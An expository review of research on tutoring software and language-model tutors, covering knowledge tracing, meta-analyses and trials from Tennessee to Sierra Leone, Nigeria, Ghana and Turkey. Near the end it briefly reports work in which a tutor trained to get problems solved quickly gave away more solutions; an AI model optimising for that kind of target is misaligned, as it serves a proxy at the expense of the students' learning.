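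The designers of tutoring software need a map of the skills in the course. In Cognitive Tutor, an algebra program from Carnegie Mellon University, the map is a set of rules such as "if a number is added to the term with x, subtract it from both sides". *Intelligent Tutoring Systems and Learning Outcomes* (Ma, Adesope and colleagues, 2014) explains that the program matches each of the student's steps to a rule, which its designers call model tracing. Other systems store principles that every correct solution must follow, such as treating both sides of an equation alike. They respond when a step breaks one of these principles, without predicting the student's path.

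The idea goes back to SCHOLAR, a 1970 program that held a limited conversation about the geography of South America. It stored its facts separately from its wording, so in theory it could generate questions that nobody had written in advance. Another early system, BIP, assigned programming exercises that required skills the student still lacked.

An expert has to work out the acceptable steps beforehand, which limits what these systems can teach. In *Intelligent tutoring systems (ITS) for online learning*, VanLehn (2012) explains that a system can check an essay on why the sky is blue for the points that experts expect, but can help only with spelling and grammar in an essay on why the blues are popular, because nobody can anticipate the argument. Writing such a system is also expensive, though each extra student costs almost nothing.

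### Estimating mastery

Many systems estimate mastery with *Bayesian knowledge tracing*. The Additive Factors Model, which researchers fit to practice records, has accuracy rising gradually. Knowledge tracing instead assumes that a student either knows a skill or does not, and keeps a running probability that the student knows it. It needs four numbers for each skill, and these are illustrative values:

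- The probability that the student already knows the skill is 0.30.
- The probability of a correct guess by a student who does not know it is 0.20.
- The probability of a slip by a student who does know it is 0.10.
- The probability of learning the skill at each attempt is 0.20.

Suppose the student answers correctly. That happens either because the student knows the skill and does not slip (0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27) or because the student does not know it and guesses (0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14). The probability of knowing the skill is therefore

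*0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.14) = 0.66*

The student may also have learned something from the attempt, so the program adds a fifth of the remaining doubt:

*0.66 + 0.34 × 0.20 = 0.73*

After a wrong answer, the student either knew the skill and slipped (0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03) or did not know it and failed to guess (0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56):

*0.03 ÷ (0.03 + 0.56) = 0.05*

*0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.24*

Cognitive Tutor usually moves a student on when the estimate reaches 0.95. With these numbers, three correct answers in a row are enough, and a student who gets the first question wrong needs three correct answers after that. This is mastery learning without a separate test at the end of each unit.

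In its standard form, the method sets its four numbers for each skill, not each student, so it assumes that every student has the same chance of learning at each attempt. This weakness matters most for struggling students. If a student lacks an earlier skill that the problem requires, the true chance may be close to zero, but the formula still assumes 20 per cent, and its estimate of mastery stays at about 0.23 however many wrong answers follow. Unless the designers have added a rule for this, the program keeps setting the same kind of problem and leaves the student wheel-spinning. A student who only guesses can also pass by luck, since the chance of three correct guesses in a row over 30 attempts is about one in six.

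### Software compared with human tutors

VanLehn's 2011 review tested the common belief that tutoring works better the more closely the tutor follows the student. He sorted studies by how closely the tutor followed the student and compared each kind of tutoring with no tutoring.

| Kind of tutoring | Average effect compared with no tutoring |
|---|---|
| Software that checks only answers | 0.31 SD |
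| Software that checks each step | 0.76 SD |
| Software that also discusses the reasoning behind a step | 0.40 SD |
| Human tutor | 0.79 SD |

Human tutoring had a much smaller effect than Bloom's 2 SD, and software that checked each step was nearly as effective as human tutors. In ten direct comparisons, human tutors outperformed the software by 0.21 SD on average, but only three of the differences were statistically reliable. VanLehn proposed that the benefit of closer interaction levels off once a tutor responds to every step. If so, a tutor that can converse freely will not necessarily teach better than one that checks algebra line by line.

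The effects in the table are larger than a school should expect. Most of the untutored students read a text alone and solved problems without feedback, which is a weaker alternative than a lesson with a teacher. Ma and colleagues pooled 14,321 participants and compared intelligent tutoring systems with each alternative separately. Students using the systems scored 0.42 SD higher than students in teacher-led classes and did about as well as students with a human tutor or in small groups.

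### Why the pooled gains differ so much

Kulik and Fletcher (2016), in *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, pooled 50 controlled evaluations from nine countries that compared tutoring software with conventional teaching. The tutored students did better in 46, and the median effect was 0.66 SD. In a whole year group, an effect of that size would move a student from the 10th percentile to the 27th.

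Average effects were much larger on local tests than on standardized ones. In the 38 studies that used tests written locally by researchers or teachers, the average effect was 0.73 SD. In the nine that used only standardized tests, it was 0.13 SD, which would take the same student to the 12th percentile. The studies with standardized tests were also larger and mostly about Cognitive Tutor, so the test might not have caused the difference. But in an early trial of the algebra program in Pittsburgh, the same students took both kinds of test, and the effect was 0.99 SD on the local tests and 0.36 SD on the standardized ones.

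Kulik and Fletcher defend the local tests because they think these measured the problem-solving that the software taught, while the multiple-choice tests mostly rewarded recognising the right answer. That is a fair point about what the students learned, but it is less helpful to a student whom a school has judged unable to pass a standardized exam, since the student will still have to sit that exam.

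Some of the gain may also come from the explanations rather than the interaction. When comparison students read material taken from the tutoring system or watched recordings of other students using it, the median advantage of using the system fell to 0.28 SD.

### Do low achievers gain less?

In *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2013), Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper reported that the software had little or no effect on school mathematics, with average effects from 0.01 to 0.09 SD. They found that low achievers gained less than students in general and might have done worse than with ordinary lessons. They warned that software could widen the gap between strong and weak students.

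Leite, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Do intelligent tutoring systems benefit K-12 students?* They searched for rigorous studies in American schools and found 18 randomized trials comparing 11 systems with ordinary classes. The average effect was 0.271 SD, and 0.270 SD in trials aimed at low achievers. The researchers recommended using such software in elementary and middle schools whatever students' earlier achievement.

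| Students | Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper, mathematics | Leite and colleagues, all systems | Leite and colleagues, one reading system |
|---|---|---|---|
| General population | 0.05 SD | 0.216 SD | 0.500 SD |
| Low achievers | −0.16 SD | 0.270 SD | 0.278 SD |

The negative figure for low achievers comes from only three samples of students. In one, an algebra class using Cognitive Tutor ended 0.48 SD behind its comparison group after adjustment for earlier scores. Before the adjustment it was 1.57 SD behind, so the two groups were very different from the start, and no statistical correction can reliably remove a difference that large. In another, with 3,566 students, those who used an online remediation program ended 0.13 SD ahead. Kulik and Fletcher do not count that program as an intelligent tutoring system, and they object that the comparison group had no equivalent teaching. That leaves a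 randomized trial of 445 students, in which the 229 who used Cognitive Tutor for three terms ended 0.07 SD behind the others, which is close to no effect.

Low achievers did significantly worse than other students in a fixed-effect analysis, which assumes that every study estimates the same true effect. A random-effects analysis is more realistic here because it allows the true effect to differ between programs and schools. It gives the −0.16 SD in the table, with a plausible range from −0.49 to 0.18, and the difference from other students is no longer significant.

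The two reviews also cover different software. Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper covered only mathematics programs, in reports from 1997 to 2010. Half of the 77 results that Leite and colleagues pooled come from one program, which teaches reading comprehension by showing pupils how writers organise a text. Reading programs had somewhat larger effects than mathematics programs.

The average gain of 0.270 SD in trials aimed at low achievers does not show that they gain as much as other students. Each of those trials used a different program, so comparing the average with results for other students also compares different software. The reading program allows a better comparison, and there low achievers gained 0.278 SD while the general population gained 0.500 SD. Leite and colleagues report this result but still support wide use regardless of earlier achievement. Ma and colleagues found a smaller difference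 in the same direction, with an effect of 0.38 SD in studies of students who knew little about the subject and 0.48 SD in studies of mixed groups.

These reviews suggest that low achievers gain from this software, but probably no more than other students and perhaps less. A gain of 0.27 SD would move a student from the 10th percentile to the 16th.

Leite and colleagues also found smaller effects in longer programmes. The average was 0.449 SD for programmes lasting between two weeks and three months, but 0.110 SD for those lasting more than six months. Novelty and narrow tests may have inflated the effects in short trials, and students in long ones may have tired of the software. The pattern is discouraging for students who need several years of extra practice, but the estimates for the shortest and longest programmes are very imprecise.

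Programs with the same general design can also differ a lot. *A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of ALEKS on learning* (Fang, Ren and colleagues, 2019) pooled 15 studies of the program that Saga's students in Chicago and New York used on alternate days. ALEKS was as good as classroom teaching but no better. This is consistent with Saga's good results, because its students used ALEKS in addition to their normal mathematics lesson and so still got extra teaching.

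### Large trials in ordinary schools

Cognitive Tutor Algebra I has had the largest trial of any intelligent tutoring system. John Pane and colleagues at the RAND Corporation tested it in middle and high schools in seven American states, with nearly 10,000 students in each of two years. Students using the program usually spend three lessons a week with a teacher and two on the software.

In a school's first year with the program, the effect was −0.06 SD, not distinguishable from zero. In the second year, when the students were new but the teachers knew the program, it was 0.20 SD on a standardized test. That would move a student from the 10th percentile to the 14th, about the same gain as in American human tutoring programmes with over 1,000 students. Kulik and Fletcher do not break the result down by starting level, so it is unclear whether the weakest students benefited.

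A much smaller study suggests why experience matters. Koedinger and Anderson compared teachers who used a geometry tutor in a Pittsburgh high school. Students gained 0.96 SD with a teacher who knew the system, but ended 0.23 SD behind with two teachers who were new to it. The new teachers graded papers while the class worked on the computers, whereas the experienced one walked round and helped students who were stuck.

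ASSISTments takes up less of the school day because students use it for their ordinary mathematics homework. They get immediate feedback and hints online, and the teacher receives a report on which problems the class got wrong. Jeremy Roschelle and colleagues published a randomized trial of ASSISTments in 2016, with 2,850 seventh graders in 43 Maine schools. Students in the schools that used it scored about 0.18 SD higher on a standardized test at the end of the year, and those who started with low scores gained the most.

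That is the opposite of what Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper feared. One plausible reason is that weak students get the least from traditional homework, because they may practise a mistake all evening and find out days later. The trial tested the software together with training for the teachers, so its results don't show how much of the gain came from the hints.

Mingyu Feng and colleagues at the research organisation WestEd repeated the trial in 63 schools in North Carolina. The pandemic interrupted it, but the researchers could still follow the students into eighth grade. Those who had used ASSISTments were still about 0.1 SD ahead on the state test a year later. The gain is small, but most of the software trials did not measure whether gains lasted.

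### Teaching students at their own level in India

Mindspark, a program from the Indian company Educational Initiatives, is used with students who are years behind the syllabus they are taught, a problem that most American trials do not cover. Karthik Muralidharan, Abhijeet Singh and Alejandro Ganimian tested it with 619 students from government middle schools in Delhi and published the results in 2019. In mathematics, the average sixth grader in their sample was about two and a half years behind the curriculum and the average ninth grader more than four years behind, but the schools still taught the official syllabus for each grade.

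Mindspark tests each student and sets work at that student's level, so a 13-year-old may be doing arithmetic meant for a nine-year-old. Researchers held a lottery for free places at after-school centres that used the software. Students spent half of each 90-minute session on the software and half in a group of about 15 with a teaching assistant.

After four and a half months, lottery winners scored 0.37 SD higher than losers in mathematics and 0.23 SD higher in Hindi. These intent-to-treat estimates include the many winners who attended irregularly. The researchers estimated that a student who came for 90 days would gain 0.60 SD in mathematics and 0.39 SD in Hindi.

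Students at every starting level gained about the same amount from the software. This was a much bigger change for the weakest third than for the rest, because similar students who lost the lottery made almost no progress in that time. A teacher could have concluded that these weaker students were unable to learn mathematics, when their lessons were several years too advanced for them. This is some of the strongest evidence in the software trials that a judgement about students can reflect the teaching they received.

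Even so, the gain did not bring them up to grade level. The programme had no clear effect on scores in the schools' own mathematics exams, which covered the official syllabus. The trial tested the software, the assistant and the extra hours together, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

Muralidharan and Singh later tested Mindspark in government schools in Rajasthan, during the school day instead of after it. The gains were about 0.2 SD in each subject after a year and a half. This was smaller and slower than in Delhi, but still substantial for software that used existing school time.

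### The Navy's Digital Tutor

The largest reported gains from an intelligent tutoring system come from the US Navy. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, paid for a Digital Tutor to train sailors as information systems technicians, who keep a ship's or base's computer networks running. Its designers modelled it on expert human tutors working one-to-one. Kulik and Fletcher summarise two evaluations of it, both of which Fletcher carried out, alone or with a colleague.

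| | Pensacola, 2010 | San Diego, 2011–12 |
|---|---|---|
| Trainees using the Digital Tutor | 20 | 12 |
| Trainees in the classroom course | 20 | 12 |
| Length of the Digital Tutor course | 8 weeks | 16 weeks |
| Length of the classroom course | 17 weeks | 35 weeks |
| Average effect | 1.97 SD | 3.18 SD |

Both groups took a four-hour written test and a half-hour oral exam before a review board. In San Diego, teams of three were also tested on real requests for technical help. Trainees who used the Digital Tutor did far better than the other group, with less than half the training time. The Digital Tutor's effects were so far above the other 48 in the review that Kulik and Fletcher replaced them with a lower value when they calculated some averages.

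The 3.18 SD gain is not a reliable estimate of what software could achieve elsewhere. With 12 people in each group, a few unusually good or bad trainees can shift the average a lot. The tests came from a third party but covered what the course was meant to teach. Trainees for one technical job also vary less than the general population, which makes the effect size larger.

The course also took far more time than any school programme described here. If trainees worked a 40-hour week, the 16 weeks came to 640 hours, about eight times the most that Saga's students received in a year. The comparison group trained for even longer, so hours alone do not explain the difference between the groups. But a school that gave students 40 minutes of software a week could not expect similar results.

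The main obstacle to applying the result to weak learners is that the trainees had been selected. Beyond the legal minimum for enlistment, the Navy uses aptitude scores to decide who may train for each job. All 64 trainees had passed this selection process, which is meant to keep out people the Navy expects to fail. The review does not report their entry scores or give separate results for the lowest scorers. The two evaluations therefore do not show whether recruits just above the legal minimum, like the low scorers in the Army's 1969 study, could learn the job this way.

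## Trials of language-model tutors against ordinary lessons

A language-model tutor can reply to remarks for which an intelligent tutoring system has no hint. If a student solving 3x + 5 = 20 types "you have to move the 5 over," the tutor can ask what the student did to each side of the equation. It can also discuss an essay on why the blues are popular, which VanLehn gave as an example of a task that older software can't handle.

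### How the tutor works

A large language model is a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to predict how a text continues. Developers can turn one into a tutor by writing a *prompt*, a set of instructions that the model receives before the student's messages. The prompt might tell the model to ask one question at a time and never give the final answer. Such instructions are the simplest guardrails. Each time the student sends a message, the model receives the prompt, the conversation so far and, in some products, the exercise on the screen and information about the student, and then writes a reply.

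The model keeps no running estimate of mastery, as Bayesian knowledge tracing does. It can adapt to a student only through what the student writes and what developers pass along, so products differ considerably in how much they add to it. Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, accompanies the company's ordinary exercises. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes how the software picks exercises based on each pupil's latest test scores, much as older software would, while Khanmigo supplies the conversation. When one pupil asked what "perpendicular" meant, Khanmigo explained that two lines meet to make a square corner, then asked the pupil to find such lines in the picture.

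At the other extreme, De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025), in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, tested Microsoft Copilot, a free general-purpose chatbot, with prompts that students copied from a lesson guide. This approach avoids the expense of writing a bank of questions sorted by difficulty. But nobody checks the explanations beforehand, and the model sometimes confidently states false things. The Nigerian teachers in the trial learned to warn students about this.

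### Remedial classes in Tennessee

The most useful trial for judging how language-model tutors affect struggling pupils ran in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, during the 2024–25 and 2025–26 school years. Pupils in these schools who score low on the district's mathematics test, or whose teachers refer them, attend a daily remedial class of 25 to 40 minutes in groups of roughly four to eight. Those in the trial started about 0.67 SD below their grade average, at roughly the 25th percentile, and about a quarter had a special-education designation. They are closer to students judged unteachable than the participants in the other trials described here, none of which selected students for being behind.

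In each school, Oreopoulos and Low randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend the remedial class on Khan Academy with Khanmigo, which gave 28 grade groups with the programme and 25 without. The other grades kept their usual remedial teaching, which in 14 of the 18 schools already included practice software without a chatbot. The trial therefore compared two kinds of remedial class, so one would expect a small difference.

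Pupils in the programme's grades gained about 0.06 SD more over a school year, enough to move a pupil from the 25th percentile to the 27th. The gain was 0.02 SD in the first year, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.08 SD in the second, when pupils practised more. The overall effect is only just statistically significant by the usual standard. It was also measured with the same test that the software used to choose each pupil's exercises. The researchers had planned to check it against Tennessee's state test, which has no such link, but those results were not ready.

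These figures include pupils who had left the remedial class because their scores rose. By the last term, they made up 40 per cent of the pupils in the analysis. Oreopoulos and Low kept them in because excluding them would have left out the pupils who had improved. For pupils who took part throughout the second year, they estimate a gain of 0.14 SD, which would move a pupil from the 25th percentile to the 30th. This estimate is too high if pupils who left kept some of the benefit.

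Whether pupils left the class also shows how lasting their label was, since the district had judged them to be below a set standard. Of the first year's pupils who were still in the study the next autumn, 46 per cent were above the threshold for remedial help, so the label was often temporary, with or without Khanmigo. The programme made no detectable difference to a pupil's chance of leaving the class. The estimated effect was a rise of two percentage points, but the data are consistent with anything from a fall of seven to a rise of 11.

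The programme added about $15 per pupil per year to the cost of the remedial class, which the district was already staffing. Daily human tutoring in Chicago produced about twice the gain for participants, but at more than 200 times the extra cost. For a district that cannot afford tutors, a small gain for $15 per pupil is good value.

The programme is much less impressive as a way to raise the skill ceiling. Oreopoulos and Low estimate a gain of 0.0072 SD per hour of practice. At that rate, a pupil would need about 61 hours to gain the 0.44 SD that separates the 10th percentile from the 20th. Pupils in the programme's grades averaged 10.8 hours in the second year, so this would take nearly six years, assuming every year adds as much as the first. Later years may add less. Among pupils who were in remedial classes in both years, those new to the programme in the second year gained 0.22 SD,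 while those in their second year of it gained 0.09 SD. But this group is small and excludes pupils who had caught up, so the difference may not be real.

### Pupils seldom asked for help

To see how pupils used the tutor, Oreopoulos and Low matched 563 pupils' messages from the second year to about 100,000 exercise sessions, each lasting from the start of one exercise to the start of the next. Almost every pupil (96 per cent) messaged Khanmigo at least once, but the median pupil messaged it on only a third of the days they practised and in 17 per cent of the sessions in which they made a mistake.

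Most of the messages were short. About 39 per cent were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions and 24 per cent were clicks on suggested prompts. Another 13 per cent were replies such as "idk" or requests for the answer, and 9 per cent had nothing to do with mathematics. Only 14.5 per cent contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Bare answers may be less of a bad sign than they look, since a tutor that keeps asking questions will get a lot of them. One pupil demanded the answer because the exercise had already been marked wrong and the pupil saw no point in doing it again. That reasoning makes sense for a pupil who cares about the mark, and guardrails will not change it.

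Pupils who mastered more skills a week gained more on the test. After accounting for the number of skills mastered, pupils who chatted more did not gain more. Pupils chose how much to chat, so this cannot prove that the chats were useless. But the gain per hour was within the range that another study found for Khan Academy without the AI, from 0.0047 SD on average to 0.0086 SD in the classrooms that used it most efficiently. Well-chosen exercises alone can explain the Tennessee gains. Trials that switch only the AI on or off are needed to test whether it added anything.

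The researchers think the obstacle was getting pupils to engage. In January 2026 Khan Academy made the chat window open by itself, but pupils sent no more messages than before. The trial is therefore weak evidence about what a language-model tutor could do for a struggling pupil who used it a lot, but good evidence about what happens when a school gives struggling pupils such a tutor and sets aside time for it.

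### Did the weakest pupils in Tennessee gain less?

Oreopoulos and Low found no significant difference in the effect by starting score. They estimated that a pupil who started 1 SD higher gained 0.013 SD more per term, with a plausible range from 0.07 SD less to 0.09 SD more. The average gain was 0.04 SD per term, so a pupil 1 SD below the typical remedial pupil might have gained nothing, or more than twice the average.

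Pupils with a special-education designation gained almost exactly as much as the rest, and this estimate is a little more precise. The data rule out a difference of more than about 0.06 SD per term in either direction, but that limit is still larger than the average gain. The trial therefore gives no reason to think that weaker pupils were left out, though it could easily have failed to detect this.

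### Half the mathematics lessons in Sierra Leone

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a much larger effect from a trial in Port Loko District, Sierra Leone, which the company ran with the organisation Fab AI. The trial enrolled 1,763 students aged 13 and over in 48 mathematics classes at 12 schools. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly chose half of the classes to use Guided Learning, a mode of Google's Gemini chatbot that asks questions and tries not to give solutions. For eight weeks, teachers used Guided Learning in two of their four weekly lessons. Each pair of students shared a device. The teacher wrote the opening prompts, walked round the room and led a discussion at the end.

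Classes used Gemini for an average of about 15 hours in place of ordinary lessons, so extra teaching time cannot explain the result, as it might in an after-school programme. Many teachers taught both Gemini classes and ordinary ones, which makes it less likely that better teachers explain it. Google used another Gemini model to analyse the conversations, and found that 97 per cent of messages were in on-topic conversations and only 2 per cent of the chatbot's messages gave a direct solution.

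*Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning* (Khawar, Ogando Portela and Valdes Aspillaga, 2025) found an intent-to-treat effect of 0.258 SD among the 1,423 students who sat both tests, enough to take a student from the 10th percentile to the 15th. An outside company wrote and scored the tests without knowing which students had used Gemini. The plausible range is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49 SD. The researchers had calculated in their preregistered plan that the trial could reliably detect effects of 0.257 SD or more, and the estimate was barely above that threshold.

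Students who started with stronger mathematics gained more. Google's estimate can be written as

*effect = 0.250 + 0.195 × starting score*

where the starting score is in SD above or below the average. A student 1 SD above the average gained about 0.45 SD. For a student 1 SD below, the formula gives

*0.250 − 0.195 = 0.055*

or about 0.06 SD, less than a quarter of the average effect. If the errors in the two numbers are independent, the plausible range for that student is roughly −0.2 to 0.3 SD.

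The formula is unreliable for students much further below the average. It predicts no effect for a student about 1.3 SD below the average and a loss of 0.14 SD for a student 2 SD below. The trial didn't show that the weakest students were harmed. The researchers fitted a straight line, and its slope depends largely on the many students near the middle. Very few students started as low as 2 SD below the average, and the effect on them could level off instead of continuing to fall. A test can also miss what such students learn if most of the questions are too hard for them both before and after the tutoring.

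The programme raised scores by about 0.35 SD in grade 8 but lowered them by 0.08 SD in grade 7, a small but statistically significant loss. Both grades sat the same tests, so grade 7 students probably tended to start with lower scores. The apparent advantage for stronger students may therefore partly be an advantage for older ones, perhaps because the younger classes used the chatbot less well. Only 16 of the 48 classes were in grade 7, which is too few to settle the question.

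Google suspects that motivation, reading and familiarity with computers hold back students who start behind. Its data offer little support for reading as a factor. Students' gains did not vary detectably with their scores on an English reading test, and those at the lowest reading level gained about as much as the rest. But students worked in pairs, so a weak reader may have had a partner who could read the screen aloud. Google's announcement, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026), acknowledges that students with stronger mathematics benefited most and says that the tools should do most for those who need them most.

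### English after school in Nigeria

De Simone and colleagues ran their trial with Copilot in nine public schools in Benin City in June and July 2024. First-year senior secondary students, typically aged 15, could volunteer. A lottery offered places to 657 of them, and another 671 were the comparison group. The programme consisted of twelve 90-minute sessions after school, 18 hours in total. Students again shared computers in pairs, with a teacher present to guide them.

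At the end, students offered a place scored 0.31 SD higher on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI, and 0.24 SD higher on the English questions alone. They also scored 0.21 SD higher on their school's own English exam, which covered the whole year's content. The exam result is the most encouraging, because a gain limited to the material in the sessions would hardly show up there.

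The trial cannot separate the chatbot's effect from that of everything else that came with it, because the volunteers got up to 18 more hours of English in a room with a teacher, while the comparison group got no extra lessons. De Simone and colleagues argue, reasonably, that extra teacher time in such large groups usually does little, but the trial did not test this.

In addition, 36 per cent of the students offered a place and 50 per cent of the others missed the final test. The programme would look less effective than it was if the weaker comparison students stayed away, and more effective if the stronger ones did. After adjusting for the kinds of students who were missing, the researchers still found an effect of 0.19 SD on English and 0.13 SD on the school exam. Without one large school, the overall effect falls from 0.31 to 0.16 SD and is no longer clearly different from zero. A World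 Bank review by San Martin and Sajid (2025) reproduced every table and figure in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, so the doubts are about the study's design rather than its calculations.

Here too, students with higher earlier scores gained more. The effect on the whole test was 0.31 SD for a student with an average score on an earlier exam and rose by 0.15 SD for each SD above that. A student 1 SD below the average would have gained about 0.16 SD, half as much as the average student but well above the figure for Sierra Leone. Stronger students also attended slightly more sessions.

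De Simone and colleagues also estimated the effect of a longer programme. Each day of attendance was associated with a gain of about 0.031 SD, so 72 sessions over a school year would give 2.23 SD, more than Bloom claimed for human tutoring. I would not expect a gain close to that, because the estimate assumes that the gain per session stays constant, and the trial had only twelve sessions over six weeks. Longer programmes also had much smaller effects in the trials of older software that Leite and colleagues pooled.

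### A mathematics tutor on WhatsApp in Ghana

Rori is a mathematics tutor that runs on basic phones through WhatsApp. It is partly an older kind of software, with over 500 short pre-written lessons. If a student gets stuck, it gives a hint and then a worked solution. Language models help it to interpret what students type and to talk with them about their goals.

Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues (2024), in *Effective and Scalable Math Support*, tested Rori in 11 schools in the Rising Academies network, which developed it. Students in five schools used Rori for two half-hour sessions a week during a study period, while those in the other six carried on as usual. Over eight months in 2023, the Rori group improved by 5.1 points on a 35-question test and the others by 2.1, an effect of 0.36 standard deviations. Rori cost about $5 per student to run.

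This evidence is weaker than one would expect from the 477 students who sat both tests, because so few schools took part. The researchers assigned whole schools but analysed the results as though they had assigned students individually. If one or two of the five Rori schools had a good year for other reasons, that would look like an effect of the software. The Rori students also got an hour a week of extra mathematics practice that the comparison students did not.

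Henkel and colleagues do not report separate results for weak students, but the spread of scores shrank more in the Rori group (from an SD of 8.7 points to 7.3) than in the comparison group (from 8.8 to 8.1). The weakest students may have gained most, or the test may have been too easy to measure the strongest students' gains. Some older students got full marks on the first test, and all the questions came from the curriculum for grades 3 to 5, although some students were in grade 8. However, students who missed the second test had lower scores on the first, so the weakest were under-represented.

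The result may also depend on the developer running the schools. J-PAL's *AI, implementation and academic outcomes in low-resource settings* describes a small study in 24 schools, including government schools and private schools outside the developer's network. J-PAL's *Scaling AI-Powered Math Tutoring Across Diverse Educational Contexts* proposes a full-scale trial to follow.

### Physics students at Harvard

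The best-known trial of a language-model tutor, reported in *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2024), involved Harvard undergraduates, not students judged unteachable. Each student took one physics lesson in class and another at home with an AI tutor, in random order. On tests straight afterwards, the students gained about twice as much from the AI lesson. The in-class lessons were a demanding comparison. Miller said in the Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) that the course was already "very, very well taught".

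The tutor was instructed to encourage students to try a problem before it revealed the answer, according to the broadcaster KQED. Kestin also gave it the feedback notes he had planned to use in class, so it had far more guidance than Copilot had in Nigeria.

The result shows that a carefully built tutor can quickly teach new material to students who can already read a physics problem, notice that they are confused and ask about it. The Tennessee pupils seldom used those skills. Even for the Harvard students, two lessons and an immediate test cannot show what happens over a year.

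### Why "years of learning" mislead

Ghahramani writes that the eight-week gain in the Sierra Leone trial represents roughly 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. De Simone and colleagues put the gain in the Nigerian trial at 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling, and Henkel and colleagues put the gain in the Ghanaian trial at about one extra year.

The conversion divides the effect by the amount that students normally gain in a year:

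*years of learning = effect size ÷ typical gain in a year*

A gain of 0.258 SD equals 1.2 to 1.7 years of schooling only if a typical year adds about 0.15 to 0.21 SD. That is the usual pace in poorer countries, and the result in years is large because the yearly gain is so small. The conversion becomes absurd when the comparison group's gain is close to zero. In Sierra Leone, the comparison classes' scores rose by only 0.007 SD over the term, so the same method would make the programme equivalent to about 37 terms of school.

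The two numbers also measure different things. A year of school covers a whole syllabus, while half of the test questions in Sierra Leone came from topics taught during the eight weeks. The two-year figure from Nigeria is based on a score that includes questions about AI, which a student might not study in two ordinary years of school.

The problem with converting effect sizes into years of progress matters most for students who are far behind, because they might believe they had caught up. By the same conversion, the 0.37 SD that Delhi students gained in mathematics with Mindspark is about two years' progress, which should have brought the younger ones nearly up to grade level. Yet their school exam scores showed no clear gain. Percentiles are harder to misread. An effect of 0.258 SD moves an average student from the 50th percentile to the 60th.

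None of the trials in Africa retested students months later, and it is unclear from the Tennessee trial whether its small first-year gain lasted through the summer. So there is no evidence yet on whether gains from a language-model tutor last.

### Starting level and gains

The table shows the effects alongside the students' starting levels. I calculated the figures for weaker students in Sierra Leone and Nigeria from the researchers' formulas.

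| Trial | Where students started | Average effect | Who gained most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee | Remedial classes, about 0.67 SD below average | 0.06 SD a year; 0.14 SD for full participation in the second year | No detectable difference, but a wide margin of error |
| Sierra Leone | Whole classes in grades 7 and 8 | 0.26 SD after eight weeks | Stronger students; about 0.06 SD for a student 1 SD below average |
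| Nigeria | Volunteers aged about 15 | 0.31 SD after six weeks (0.24 SD in English) | Stronger students; about 0.16 SD for a student 1 SD below average |
| Ghana | Students aged about 12, with a test of grade 3 to 5 mathematics | 0.36 SD after eight months | Not reported |
| Harvard | Undergraduates at a highly selective university | About twice the gain from a class | No weak students took part |

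## Trials that isolate what the AI adds, and when it harms learning

The remedial trial in Tennessee did not show whether Khanmigo added anything to Khan Academy's exercises. Other researchers have tested what AI adds by giving everyone the same lesson or software and changing only the AI. The closest comparisons showed smaller gains than the African trials, and in some of these comparisons students with AI learned less than students without it.

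### Scores with the tool and scores without it

In these trials, harm usually means that students learned less with AI than they would have from ordinary practice. Suppose a student can solve four problems in ten alone. With a chatbot, the student hands in nine correct answers, but on a test without it a week later, the student again solves four. A classmate who began at the same level and practised without AI now solves six. A trial would report that AI harmed learning, although the first student learned nothing rather than losing skill.

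The gap between homework and exam scores is widest for weak students. A weak student who solves nine homework problems with the AI's help hands in the same work as a strong student who would have solved nine alone, so a teacher who sees only the homework cannot tell which student needs help. The school might stop regarding the weaker student as a problem and be surprised by the exam results.

aiX Weekly (2026), a newsletter on AI in higher education, summarises a study that tracked 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12. After they took up AI, their homework scores rose by 18 per cent and they finished about 30 per cent faster, but within six months their exam scores had fallen by 20 per cent. The researchers put roughly 80 per cent of the decline down to students who had the AI do their homework. Nobody assigned these students to use AI, so those who took it up may have differed from the rest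 in other ways.

A small randomized trial by Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2025), *Generative AI alone may not be enough*, found a milder version of the same pattern among 148 university students in an introductory course on mathematical proof. Half got a chatbot and a program that highlights errors in draft proofs, and the others waited until after the next midterm exam to get them. On the homework in between, students with the tools averaged 99.6 per cent and those without averaged 96.6. The two groups' midterm scores did not differ significantly.

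### Open access and guardrails in Turkey

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial of this kind, run with high-school mathematics students in Turkey. One group practised without AI. A second could chat freely with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and a third used a version of GPT-4 with guardrails. All three groups later sat an exam without AI.

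Both AI groups did better in practice than the students without AI, and the group with guardrails did best. On the exam, the group with open access scored 17 per cent lower than the students without AI, while the group with guardrails scored about the same as the students without AI. Guardrails therefore removed the harm but did not lead to any extra learning, even though the students who had them did best in practice.

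Students with open access probably avoided the effort that practice is meant to require. Copying an answer is quicker than working it out, but a student who copies does not find out which step they could not have done. The model's training can make this worse. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, a survey by Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026), describes work with simulated students in which a tutor trained to get problems solved quickly gave away more of the solutions.

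It is harder to explain why the tutor with guardrails did not help. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) suggests that students may have lost interest once they realised the tutor would not give them answers. The comparison was also fairly demanding, because the students without AI were practising the same mathematics.

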